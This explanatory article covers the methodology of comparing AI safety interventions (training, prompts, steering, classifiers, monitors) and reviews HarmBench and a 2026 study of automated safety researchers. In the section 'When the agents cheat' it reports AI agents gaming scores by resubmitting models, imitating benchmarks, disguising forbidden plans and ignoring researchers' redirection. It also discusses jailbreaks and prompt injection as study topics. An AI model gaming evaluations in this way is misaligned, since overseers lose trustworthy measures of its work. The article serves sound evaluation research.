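# Comparing AI Safety Interventions Head to Head

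## What a head-to-head comparison is and what it can show

A head-to-head comparison of AI safety interventions is an experiment in which researchers apply two or more interventions to the same AI system and score the results in the same way. An intervention is a deliberate change to a system, meant to make it behave more safely. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the unsafe behaviour ranges from explaining how to make a nerve agent to flattering a user who is about to make a bad decision. Head-to-head comparisons are the most direct way to learn which intervention works best, by how much, and how much less useful it makes the system. Developers have many interventions to choose from but much less evidence on these questions.

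### The kinds of intervention

Preference training changes the model itself. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, marks the better one in each pair, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that answers like the better one become more likely. If the request is for help stealing a car, the better answer would be a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a separate reward model that scores answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly.

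A developer can use a system prompt to place instructions before every conversation without changing the model's weights. For example, the prompt might tell a homework helper not to give medical advice. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompting as a form of alignment that requires no training. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend.

A model computes each answer through layers of internal numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes early methods in which researchers run a model on opposing prompts, take the difference between the resulting activations, and add that difference to the model's activations in later conversations. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), researchers can use steering to increase or reduce sycophancy, a model's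 tendency to agree with whatever its user believes, without retraining the model.

Input and output classifiers are programs separate from the model. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Either can block text it scores as dangerous. For example, an input classifier can stop a question about nerve agents from reaching the model.

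Monitoring detects unsafe behaviour and leaves the response to someone else. A company that runs a coding agent might have a monitor flag every session in which the agent tries to delete logs, so that an engineer can look. Some monitors read the text of the conversation, while others, called probes, read the model's activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) distinguishes monitoring from control, which reduces unsafe behaviour. In practice the two can overlap, because a monitor can trigger a rule that blocks the answer, as it does in one of the paper's experiments.

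### The terms of a comparison

Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes gives out other customers' addresses, and its developer wants to know whether a new system prompt or an output classifier would do more to stop it. She runs three copies of the chatbot, one unchanged, one with the new prompt, and one with the classifier. Each copy is an arm, identical to the others except for the intervention. The arm against which she judges an intervention is its comparator, which may be the system with no intervention, the system under current practice, or a rival intervention. The choice of comparator matters because both interventions might leak far fewer addresses than today's chatbot but be indistinguishable from each other.

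The estimand is the exact quantity she wants to estimate. It must specify the interventions, the system, the use and the outcome, so "Does the classifier work?" is too loose. One estimand is the difference between the prompt arm and the classifier arm in the share of address-fishing requests that succeed on this chatbot, when the requests are like those its customers send.

How much better one intervention is than another can depend on the system being tested. Guan and colleagues compared DPO with three steering methods on three openly available models. They attacked the models with AIM, a stock jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's refusals). On average, the attack succeeded 41% of the time with no intervention, 31% with the best steering method and 3% with DPO. They then trained the models further on ordinary harmless data, much as a business might when customising a model, and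 the figures rose to 74%, 60% and 44%. DPO did better than steering both times, but its lead was 28 percentage points before the further training and 17 after it.

Efficacy is how well an intervention works under test conditions, and effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use. The distinction comes from medicine. According to Pharmacy Times, regulators approve drugs based on controlled trials, which may be a poor guide to results in everyday practice. Nearly all the AI evidence so far concerns efficacy, and a model may behave differently in a test than in comparable real use (the evaluation-production gap).

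### Comparing models and comparing interventions

To judge whether a model is safe, somebody has to decide how often a given failure may happen in a given use, and then find out whether it happens more often than that. A head-to-head comparison alone cannot show whether the model is safe, because intervention A can beat intervention B while both leave the system unfit for release.

Leaderboards compare models on safety. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models. FAR.AI tested them under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The ranking can help someone choose among those four products, but it is almost useless to a developer who needs to know whether one safety intervention works better than another.

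Suppose a company called Alder makes its chatbot safe by preference training, and another called Birch uses activation steering. An independent tester sends both chatbots the same 1,000 harmful requests. Alder's complies with 20 and Birch's with 80. This result doesn't show that preference training works better than steering, because the two systems differ in other ways. Alder's model is much larger, its training data contained no chemistry papers, it sits behind an input filter that Birch doesn't have, and its system prompt is several pages long. Any one of these could account for the whole gap. Steering could even be the better technique, if Birch's model would have complied with 200 requests without it. To find out, someone has to test the same model, such as Birch's, with steering, with preference training, and with neither, while keeping everything else the same.

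*SafeRI* (2026) presents a safety method for models that read both images and text. The method applies its correction only at the points in an answer where it detects a need. The highest safety score in the results, 90.11, belongs to SafeWork-R1, a finished model with 72 billion parameters. The paper includes that score only as an outside reference, because SafeWork-R1 has a different base model and non-public training data. To compare techniques, the paper tests DPO and the new method on the same smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Their safety scores were nearly identical, at 88.85 for DPO and 88.88 for the new method. The model's general ability score was 67.85 with no intervention, 67.64 under the new method and 44.95 under DPO.

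That is the right design, but the DPO figure is somewhat suspect. Guan and colleagues, who weren't testing a method of their own, found that DPO barely lowered their models' scores on a standard knowledge test (0.653 against 0.659). Both results may be correct, since the models and data differ. But a poorly tuned DPO arm would produce the same pattern, and using a shared base model doesn't rule that out.

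### Where the approach comes from

Doctors faced this problem first, because a drug can win approval by beating a placebo. A doctor may therefore have several approved drugs to choose from for one condition and no trial comparing any two of them. Comparative effectiveness research developed to fill that gap. In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined the field by looking for the common theme in six existing definitions, according to *Defining comparative effectiveness research* (2010). Pitt Health Policy Institute's *Definitions of Comparative Effectiveness Research (CER)* reproduces the committee's definition, under which the field produces and draws together evidence that "compares the benefits and harms of alternative methods" for preventing, diagnosing, treating and monitoring a condition, or for improving how care reaches patients. Its purpose is to help patients, clinicians,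 purchasers and policy-makers make decisions.

Much of this applies directly to AI. The definition covers harms as well as benefits, and safety interventions have harms too. The most common is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. The evidence is also meant to help someone choose between options, so it is more useful to compare an intervention with the realistic alternative than with doing nothing.

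Duckworth and Milkman (2022) point out in *A guide to megastudies* that a typical behavioural science study tests whether one idea works, so studies can pile up for years without showing which idea works best in a given setting. Their remedy is the megastudy, a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, in one sample, on one objective outcome.

In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) worked with an American gym chain to compare exercise programmes head to head. Thirty scientists from 15 universities, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes, and 61,293 gym members took part. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most effective programme gave people a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes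 had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

The researchers had also asked outside judges (behavioural practitioners, public health academics and laypeople) to forecast the results. The judges overestimated the effects roughly tenfold, and Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, but Don't Fall Into the Cynicism Trap* (2022) quotes the study's finding of "no robust correlations" between predicted and observed effects.

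Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, accepts the overestimate but doubts the rest. Each judge rated only three programmes, and the programmes averaged little more than 1,000 members each, too few to tell most of them apart. The judges therefore failed to predict an order that the experiment had not firmly established. A later megastudy avoided much of this by testing 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination on nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients and having forecasters predict results for every message. Laypeople's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6, while forecasts by the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results at all. Neither group picked the most effective message. The popular conclusion that nobody can predict such results is therefore too strong, but the people closest to an intervention do seem to be poor judges of it, and a researcher's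 confidence in a favourite safety technique is weak evidence that it will perform best.

Collins's second complaint is that the ranking from one gym chain may not hold at another. Megastudies exist because results from different settings are hard to compare, so a change of setting may also change the ranking. The complaint applies with some force to AI, because a ranking of safety techniques on one model may not hold on another.

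### HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at a common yardstick for language models. It deals with automated red teaming, the use of software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. *HarmBench* found at least nine different test set-ups in ten earlier papers. The length of the answer that the model generates before scoring, which nobody had standardised, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. This rate is the percentage of attack prompts that draw out the harmful behaviour, and it remains a very common outcome measure in this literature. *HarmBench* concluded that comparing numbers across those papers was effectively meaningless.

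HarmBench runs every comparison in the same three steps. An attack method writes prompts for each of 510 harmful behaviours. The target model answers at a set length of 512 tokens, or word pieces. One classifier then judges whether each answer attempts the behaviour, competently or not, so the score measures the model's willingness rather than its skill. HarmBench reserves 410 of the behaviours as a test set, on which nobody may tune an attack or a defence. It tested 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every model did poorly against at least one attack, and every attack had a low success rate on at least one model.

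Most of that was a comparison of models, so it has the limits of such comparisons. Robustness varied widely between model families and showed no relation to size within a family. The authors concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size, which seems fair, but comparing the 33 models could not show which part of the training mattered.

HarmBench ranks models by how well they resist attacks, and one of its entries directly tests an intervention. The paper introduces a training method called R2D2, in which the model learns to refuse a pool of attack prompts while an algorithm keeps improving them. R2D2 was applied to the base model of an existing chatbot, Zephyr 7B, using the same code, so Zephyr with and without R2D2 made a near-matched pair. R2D2 improved robustness against every attack tested. Yet Zephyr with R2D2 was only the third most robust model by average attack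 success, behind two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Someone who read only the ranking would try to copy Meta's training without knowing what it involved, while someone who looked at the matched pair would find a specific technique to use.

That test has two weaknesses that recur across the field. First, R2D2 did best against GCG, the attack algorithm it was trained on, and gained less against attacks of a different type. Second, to measure how much useful performance the intervention destroyed, the paper compared the R2D2 model's conversation score (6.0) with that of Mistral 7B Instruct (6.5) instead of plain Zephyr's, so we can't tell how much of the half-point gap R2D2 caused.

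HarmBench no longer represents the state of the art. The models it tested are several generations old, and it concentrated on defences inside the model, largely leaving out filters. Newer work, including that of Guan and colleagues, still uses its list of behaviours.

### Why such comparisons are scarce

More than two years after HarmBench, researchers still mostly test one family of techniques at a time. Guan and colleagues write that methods that work on a model's internals and methods that work on its behaviour are "almost exclusively evaluated in isolation". *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers often score each approach with metrics suited to it.

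Published figures from separate studies are hard to compare. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that its method cut unsafe answers from 15.4% to 9.9%, and that an earlier method, STAR-1, raised a safety rate from 45.4% to 93.3%. STAR-1's larger gain does not show that it is the better method, because the models, the test prompts and the definition of a safe answer all differ, and the paper warns readers against comparing the numbers. Surveys cannot fix this afterwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the main defences against jailbreaks but declines to rank them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets and inconsistent methods can sometimes make a fair comparison impossible.

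Incentives probably explain part of it. Researchers who introduce a method need it to beat something, and they gain nothing by spending a month tuning the methods they compare it with. In the neighbouring field of backdoor defences, which protect against hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, *SoK* (2025) examined the tests in 183 papers. It found outdated attacks and easy datasets, which suggests that the field may substantially overestimate how well its defences work.

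Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing steering methods directly, after finding that none existed, and included plain prompting as a comparator. Prompting beat every existing method, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) came second. Comparing steering methods only with one another could not have shown this. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more readable features, did poorly in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought them close to the fine-tuning result by choosing and labelling the features more carefully.

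Better habits would fix weak baselines, but limited access to models is a harder problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which outsiders send queries and read the outputs, from deeper levels at which they can also fine-tune a model or inspect its internals. Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls deeper access "highly limited", with exceptions such as the pre-release tests that the US and British government institutes have run. With black-box access, outsiders can compare two system prompts or put their own classifier in front of the model, but they cannot redo the preference training or steer the activations. They also usually cannot switch off the company's own filters to measure how the model behaves without any intervention.

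Researchers outside the companies compare training and steering on small open models. The largest model in Guan and colleagues' test of control methods had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in AxBench had nine billion. Only a frontier model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can find out whether the same techniques would perform best on that model.

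## Choosing the interventions and giving each a fair trial

Most unfair comparisons go wrong before anyone has a result. Somebody picks weak rivals, gives a favourite method better data or more attempts, or leaves the exact question open until the results are in. To prevent this, whoever runs the comparison should, in order, write down the estimand, choose the comparators, fix the base model, data and compute, tune every arm equally hard, and freeze each arm's description before seeing results. A study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which AI agents developed and tested safety training methods, took most of these steps with unusual care, but it skipped equal tuning in its comparison with human researchers, which makes that comparison hard to interpret.

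### Writing down the estimand

The shop chatbot's developer, who is choosing between a system prompt and a classifier, should write down her estimand before running anything. If she leaves the outcome open, she can count leaked addresses in one analysis and customer complaints in the next, then report whichever favours the classifier, even without intending to cheat.

The estimand also has to match what the developer changes. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who assigns people to an "uncivil" conversation and then reports the effect of uncivil messages, although nobody controlled the messages. The same mistake is easy to make with system prompts. A developer who tells a chatbot to be cautious has assigned an instruction, which the chatbot may not follow. Her result is the effect of the instruction, which could be small even if cautious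 answers would have prevented every leak.

An intervention is harder to evaluate when it acts many times in one session. Suppose a second program reviews each action a shopping agent proposes, such as issuing a refund, before the agent carries it out. One review can change what the agent does next, including how many more actions it proposes. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) therefore separates three quantities: the effect of a single review when later reviews are assigned at random, the effect of a single review when no later action is reviewed, and the gain from a whole policy of when to review. A company deciding whether to install the reviewer needs the policy gain. The paper also specifies in advance which points in a session are eligible for the intervention. Without that rule, an experimenter could look at the results and drop the points where reviewing did harm.

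### Choosing the comparators

Interventions belong in the same comparison if the same person could choose between them. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has only prompts and filters to choose from, so its comparison should test several of each. The model's developer has more options, so its comparison should cover more kinds of intervention.

Nearly every comparison should include an unmodified copy of the model, because without it nobody can tell whether either intervention does anything. But beating that copy proves little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a program to pursue reward with no safety limit. A new algorithm designed for safety will naturally commit fewer violations than PPO. A stronger test compares it with other algorithms designed for safety and a simple rule-based controller.

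For language models, the equivalent of the simple controller is a good system prompt. It takes an afternoon to write, and in AxBench prompting beat every steering method tested. But if a researcher spends three weeks on a steering method and one minute typing "be safe and honest", the comparison will favour steering because of the unequal effort.

For a developer, the most important comparison is with current practice, which includes some mixture of training, prompts and filters. An intervention that halves harmful answers on a model without these safeguards may add nothing if the existing filter catches the same answers that the intervention prevents.

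When the intervention involves training, a less familiar comparator is worth the expense. It is a copy of the model that gets the same amount of further training on ordinary data. Guan and colleagues found that even harmless further training can make a model easier to jailbreak. This comparator separates the effect of the safety data from the effect of further training itself.

The other is a copy that gets only tuning. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents tried to improve on published machine-learning models for scientific tasks, and their gains could have come from better settings alone. The researchers therefore ran the same agent on the same hardware for the same 12 hours but allowed it only to adjust settings. On the Mars-Bench benchmark, the unrestricted agent gained 46.4 and the restricted one 4.3, because the unrestricted agent had replaced the core of the model.

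### Fixing the model, the data and the compute

If two arms start from different models, the comparison has the same flaw as comparing Alder's chatbot with Birch's. Companies update their models without changing the product name, so two arms can use the same product and still run different models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people working with or without AI, recommends pinning the exact model version for this reason. If the provider updates the model between the prompt arm and the classifier arm, the effect of the update will look like an effect of the classifier. Where the provider doesn't allow pinning, running the arms at the same time gives some protection.

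Data can make as much difference as technique. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) held the DPO training procedure fixed and changed only the preference data. A smaller, carefully selected mixture outperformed larger individual datasets across a range of benchmarks. So if one arm trains on selected pairs and the other on whatever data was publicly available, any gain from the better data will look like a gain from the method. Each arm should have access to the same pool of data, though the methods may use it differently.

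Researchers need to define compute before they can equalise it. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested Muon, a recent optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Muon performed best when every optimiser saw the same amount of data. When each had the same amount of time, the ranking depended on model size and how the optimiser was implemented, among other things. Equal data and equal time are both fair bases for comparison, but they test different things.

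An arm may exceed even a clearly stated limit. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared three systems that choose and tune models automatically, giving each the same time budget. Two treated the budget as a hard limit, but the paper's own system used it only to decide whether to start another round, so it could overrun. The paper's remedy is to report the time each arm used alongside the time it was allowed.

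Safety interventions add a complication because their costs fall at different times. A developer pays for preference training once, but pays for a classifier on every request. The simplest solution is to give each intervention the same development budget and report the running cost separately.

### Tuning every arm equally hard

Every intervention has settings, such as how strongly to steer, the threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer, and how long to train. A researcher who has worked on one method for months will have found good settings for it, often without counting the attempts, while the method it is compared with runs on its default settings.

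The best evidence on how much equal tuning matters comes from research on optimisers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined claims that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. They found that changing a single setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. Once they had tuned all the optimisers with equal care, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and on their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the best rival was only about 1.1 times as fast.

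Giving each arm the same settings doesn't solve the problem. Weight decay, for example, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) concluded that researchers need to tune DPO afresh for each model, dataset and evaluation goal. It also found that the usual shortcut of choosing the settings with the lowest error on data held back from training was a poor guide to benchmark performance. These findings are another reason to be wary of the large loss of capability that *SafeRI* reported for DPO.

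Each arm needs, in the words of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, "a comparable opportunity to perform well". In practice, each should get the same number of trials, the same working hours, the same practice questions and the same rule for choosing its best version. The shop's developer might choose the version of each intervention that leaks the fewest addresses while refusing no more than 2% of harmless requests. She should also publish the range of settings she searched for each arm, so that readers can see whether any arm was searched only superficially.

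*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) ran up to 200 tuning trials for each algorithm on each task in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward. Good settings often turned up early, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so the paper suggests 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. In 92% of cases, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds (the random starting points of a training run). Repeating a badly tuned intervention with five seeds doesn't show how well it would do with better settings.

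An equal number of trials is still a rough standard, because a method with ten settings needs more trials than a method with one. Careful tuning doesn't guarantee agreement either. Semenov and colleagues benchmarked optimisers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues, and ranked the optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Two fair comparisons can produce different rankings if they hold different things fixed, which is a good reason to specify those things in the estimand.

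Tuning also inflates the score of the winning configuration, since the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses this bias in comparisons between tuned and default systems. The correction belongs in the statistical analysis.

### Freezing each arm

Once tuning ends, the researcher should write a full description of each arm and stop changing the arms. The description should include the exact wording for the prompt arm, and the model version, the threshold and what happens after a block for the classifier arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model specifications, prompt wording, data preparation and analysis choices among the decisions that readers of a study rarely see. A researcher could nudge the result through any of them. If the developer sees that the prompt arm leaked four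 addresses in the final test, and adds a sentence that would have stopped those four, the prompt will do better on that test than with real customers.

The description should include the reason for expecting the intervention to work. Almost any result looks predictable afterwards, so an explanation dated before the results lets readers tell a successful prediction from a story made up to fit them.

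### Giving each defence its own opponent

The interventions should be frozen, but the attackers should be free to adapt, because someone who wants a model to do something harmful will change approach when the first attempt fails. Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have often done much worse once attackers adapted to them.

A fixed list of attacks also distorts the ranking. If a tester develops attacks against the unmodified model and reuses them on every arm, all the defences look better than they are, and the one that happens to disrupt those attacks looks best. Similarly, R2D2 did best in HarmBench against the attack algorithm it had trained on.

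Each arm therefore needs an opponent who knows how that arm's defence works and can change tactics in response. The opponents should have the same time, money, skill and number of attempts, just as the defences get equal tuning. If a skilled tester spends a week on the classifier and an hour on the prompt, the prompt may appear stronger because nobody tried hard to beat it. Tests for failures that don't involve an attacker, such as a chatbot flattering its users, don't need opponents, but they still need a varied set of conversations.

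### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the results of giving safety research to AI agents. The preprint's narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, fits the evidence better, because the agents worked only on failures that people had already described well enough to build benchmarks for.

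For each of ten such failures, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU (a processor suited to training AI), received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results and use almost any technique, but they could not use benchmark questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

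Much of this setup is good practice. All the methods for a given failure started from the same model, with the same compute and the same rules on data. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method and why it should work, and the system locked the paper before anyone saw a score. A monitor rejected the method if its code differed materially from the description.

The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

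closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the original model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the square root of their product if there are two, the cube root if there are three, and so on.

Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 0.40 to 0.70 and another from 0.80 to 0.82. It closes 0.50 of the gap to 1.0 on the first (0.30 out of 0.60) and 0.10 on the second (0.02 out of 0.20). The ordinary average of these fractions is 0.30, but their geometric mean is 0.22. If the second benchmark had stayed at 0.80, the geometric mean would have been zero, so a method can't earn a good score by improving a lot on one benchmark and not at all on the others.

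The formula also makes the score overly sensitive to small changes. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 means four more good answers, which could easily be luck. In this example, those four answers raise the combined score from 0 to 0.22.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | Model trained | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
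|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page) | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
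| Hallucination (claims that the source doesn't support) | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these scores, so the researchers ran further tests. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, for one, three or five turns. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and length of conversation. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading methods to test with Petri and on the larger models, they rightly treat Petri as the cleaner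 test.

Petri is closer to an adaptive opponent than a fixed benchmark is, because it invents new scenarios and can respond to what the model has just written. But it has only five turns, while a determined attacker would study one defence for days.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, but it made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but none of the winning methods helped on average on the benchmarks its team hadn't seen.

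A higher rank did not always mean a safer model. In the Petri audits for deception, where lower scores are safer, the original model scored 7.5, the top-ranked method scored 5.7, and a mid-ranked method scored 5.4. Here the study gives good evidence that the better methods beat no intervention, but almost no evidence about which of those methods is best.

### What the capability check let through

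The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They measured these with a knowledge test, a maths test and IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions. All ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, so Anthropic overstates the result when it claims in its public summary that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities".

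They passed because the check rejected a method only if its whole confidence interval, the range of plausible values around its score, lay below the original model's. With 200 questions, the score must fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for that to happen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", and their abstract claims only that the methods largely preserve capability. All ten scores fell, which is hard to attribute to chance even though no single fall is conclusive.

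A separate experiment shows how much a check on side effects can change a ranking. Agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against a set of ten harms at once, with an added rule against over-refusal. The best method that obeyed every rule scored 21.61 on a version of the same metric. Another method would have won with 48.02, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests measurably more often.

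### The missing comparators

The main experiment didn't test a system prompt, which might have been a strong alternative. One of the human researchers who took part cited an earlier experiment in which a short honesty instruction made models 9 to 12 points more honest under pressure. The study therefore doesn't show whether half an hour of training works better than a well-written, one-paragraph prompt.

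It did compare against current practice once. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5, which had optimised for the Petri audit that produced both figures. The released model's training also had to address far more than ten failures.

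An appendix to the preprint by Chen and colleagues contains the study's most direct comparison between types of training. The researchers ran the sycophancy experiment four times with the same model, benchmarks and compute per method, changing only what the agents were allowed to do. The best method closed 6.0% of the gap when the agents were limited to ordinary fine-tuning on public data, 4.5% when they could create their own data, 18.7% when they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% when they had no restrictions. The agents tried at least 150 methods in each run, so each type of training had a serious chance.

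Training technique therefore seems to matter much more for sycophancy than training data does. However, each condition had only one run, and when the researchers repeated runs in a related experiment, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure. The gap between 18.7% and 26.4% may therefore be noise, though the one between 4.5% and 26.4% is probably real.

### The comparison with human researchers

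The study also compared the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The research team implemented the ideas, trained each with three random seeds and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

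Chen and colleagues rightly do not regard this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea and never saw a score, so they could not improve it. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Wen and colleagues found the same kind of unequal tuning in optimiser research, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge it in their own work.

The deception ideas show the effect of this imbalance. The best human idea and the best automated method both relied mainly on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The human author proposed training settings as starting values to tune, but had no opportunity to tune them. The difference between the two scores probably reflects the automated method's many rounds of refinement more than the quality of the ideas.

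The scoring rule put the humans at a further disadvantage. A method got zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or failed the capability check. Only the agents could fix a method that got zero and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero.

In Anthropic's chart, automated researchers close 85% of the deception gap and humans close 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, Claude's is only 20% better.

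A fairer test would give the humans 150 scored attempts, or the agents only one. The test could instead give both sides equal money, but that would heavily favour the agents, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run (not counting the GPU) and a researcher cost $150. The study came closest to equal effort in 60 further runs. Agents started from a human idea in half of these runs and chose their own direction in the other half. The two groups did about equally well, but the agents were free to abandon the human idea once they had tried it, so this mostly shows that the starting point made little difference.

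### When the agents cheat

Having agents do the tuning may help give every arm the same effort, since an agent will run 150 trials on a rival's method as readily as on any other, but agents sometimes cheat. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that noise would produce a higher score. In others, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues found that only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three in its ranking, and that none became a reported result.

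That count covers only what the monitor noticed. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team has published three case studies of similar automated research, found such runs hard to interpret. Each run involved four to six Claude agents and produced a couple of hundred submissions in dense jargon. In the first case study, the human researcher thought all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. Closer inspection showed one had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to exploit a noisy score.

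The third run, in which the agents had to write an evidence-based blog post for AI judges to grade, went worse. Identical text scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so the agents soon stopped gathering evidence and kept resubmitting the same post. The researchers told them to try something else, but they went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened when the team repeated the task with a different model. Arcadia Impact admits that the task may have encouraged this by fixing the post's conclusion in advance. The second run was the most successful, with the agents reaching the maximum score almost at once and then designing harder tests for themselves.

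Anyone who uses agents to tune the arms of a comparison should therefore count each resubmission as another trial, and rescore each arm's final version on questions the agents have never been scored on, so that no arm benefits from a lucky earlier score. Rescoring won't show whether an agent misunderstood the purpose of the task, so somebody still has to read the logs.

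## Choosing what to measure

Equal tuning optimizes every arm as hard as possible for the chosen score, so a badly chosen score can spoil even a careful comparison. The score has to reflect the harm the interventions are meant to prevent, and one score is rarely enough. Leaving out a measure can change which intervention wins, so a comparison should record at least how often each arm fails and how badly, how many harmless requests it refuses, how much useful ability it loses, and how much time and money it takes.

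### Construct validity

A construct is the thing a tester wants to measure, such as a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice. A test has construct validity if its scores depend on that thing and not on something else. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four cities to choose from. Many people who fail the first version will pass the second, so the two versions provide different evidence about what they know. Similarly, Batalis points out that a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone rescue a failed experiment.

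Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Refusal rates are a popular way to measure this, but they can be badly misleading. The guidance gives the example of conversations about suicide and self-harm (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that refuses every such question gets an excellent refusal score, but Anthropic counts this as a failure because the model gives someone in crisis no support and doesn't direct them to human help.

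Suppose one intervention makes a model refuse all 200 test messages from distressed users. A second makes it withhold information about self-harm methods, respond kindly and suggest a helpline. The first scores much higher on refusal rate, although almost any clinician would prefer the second.

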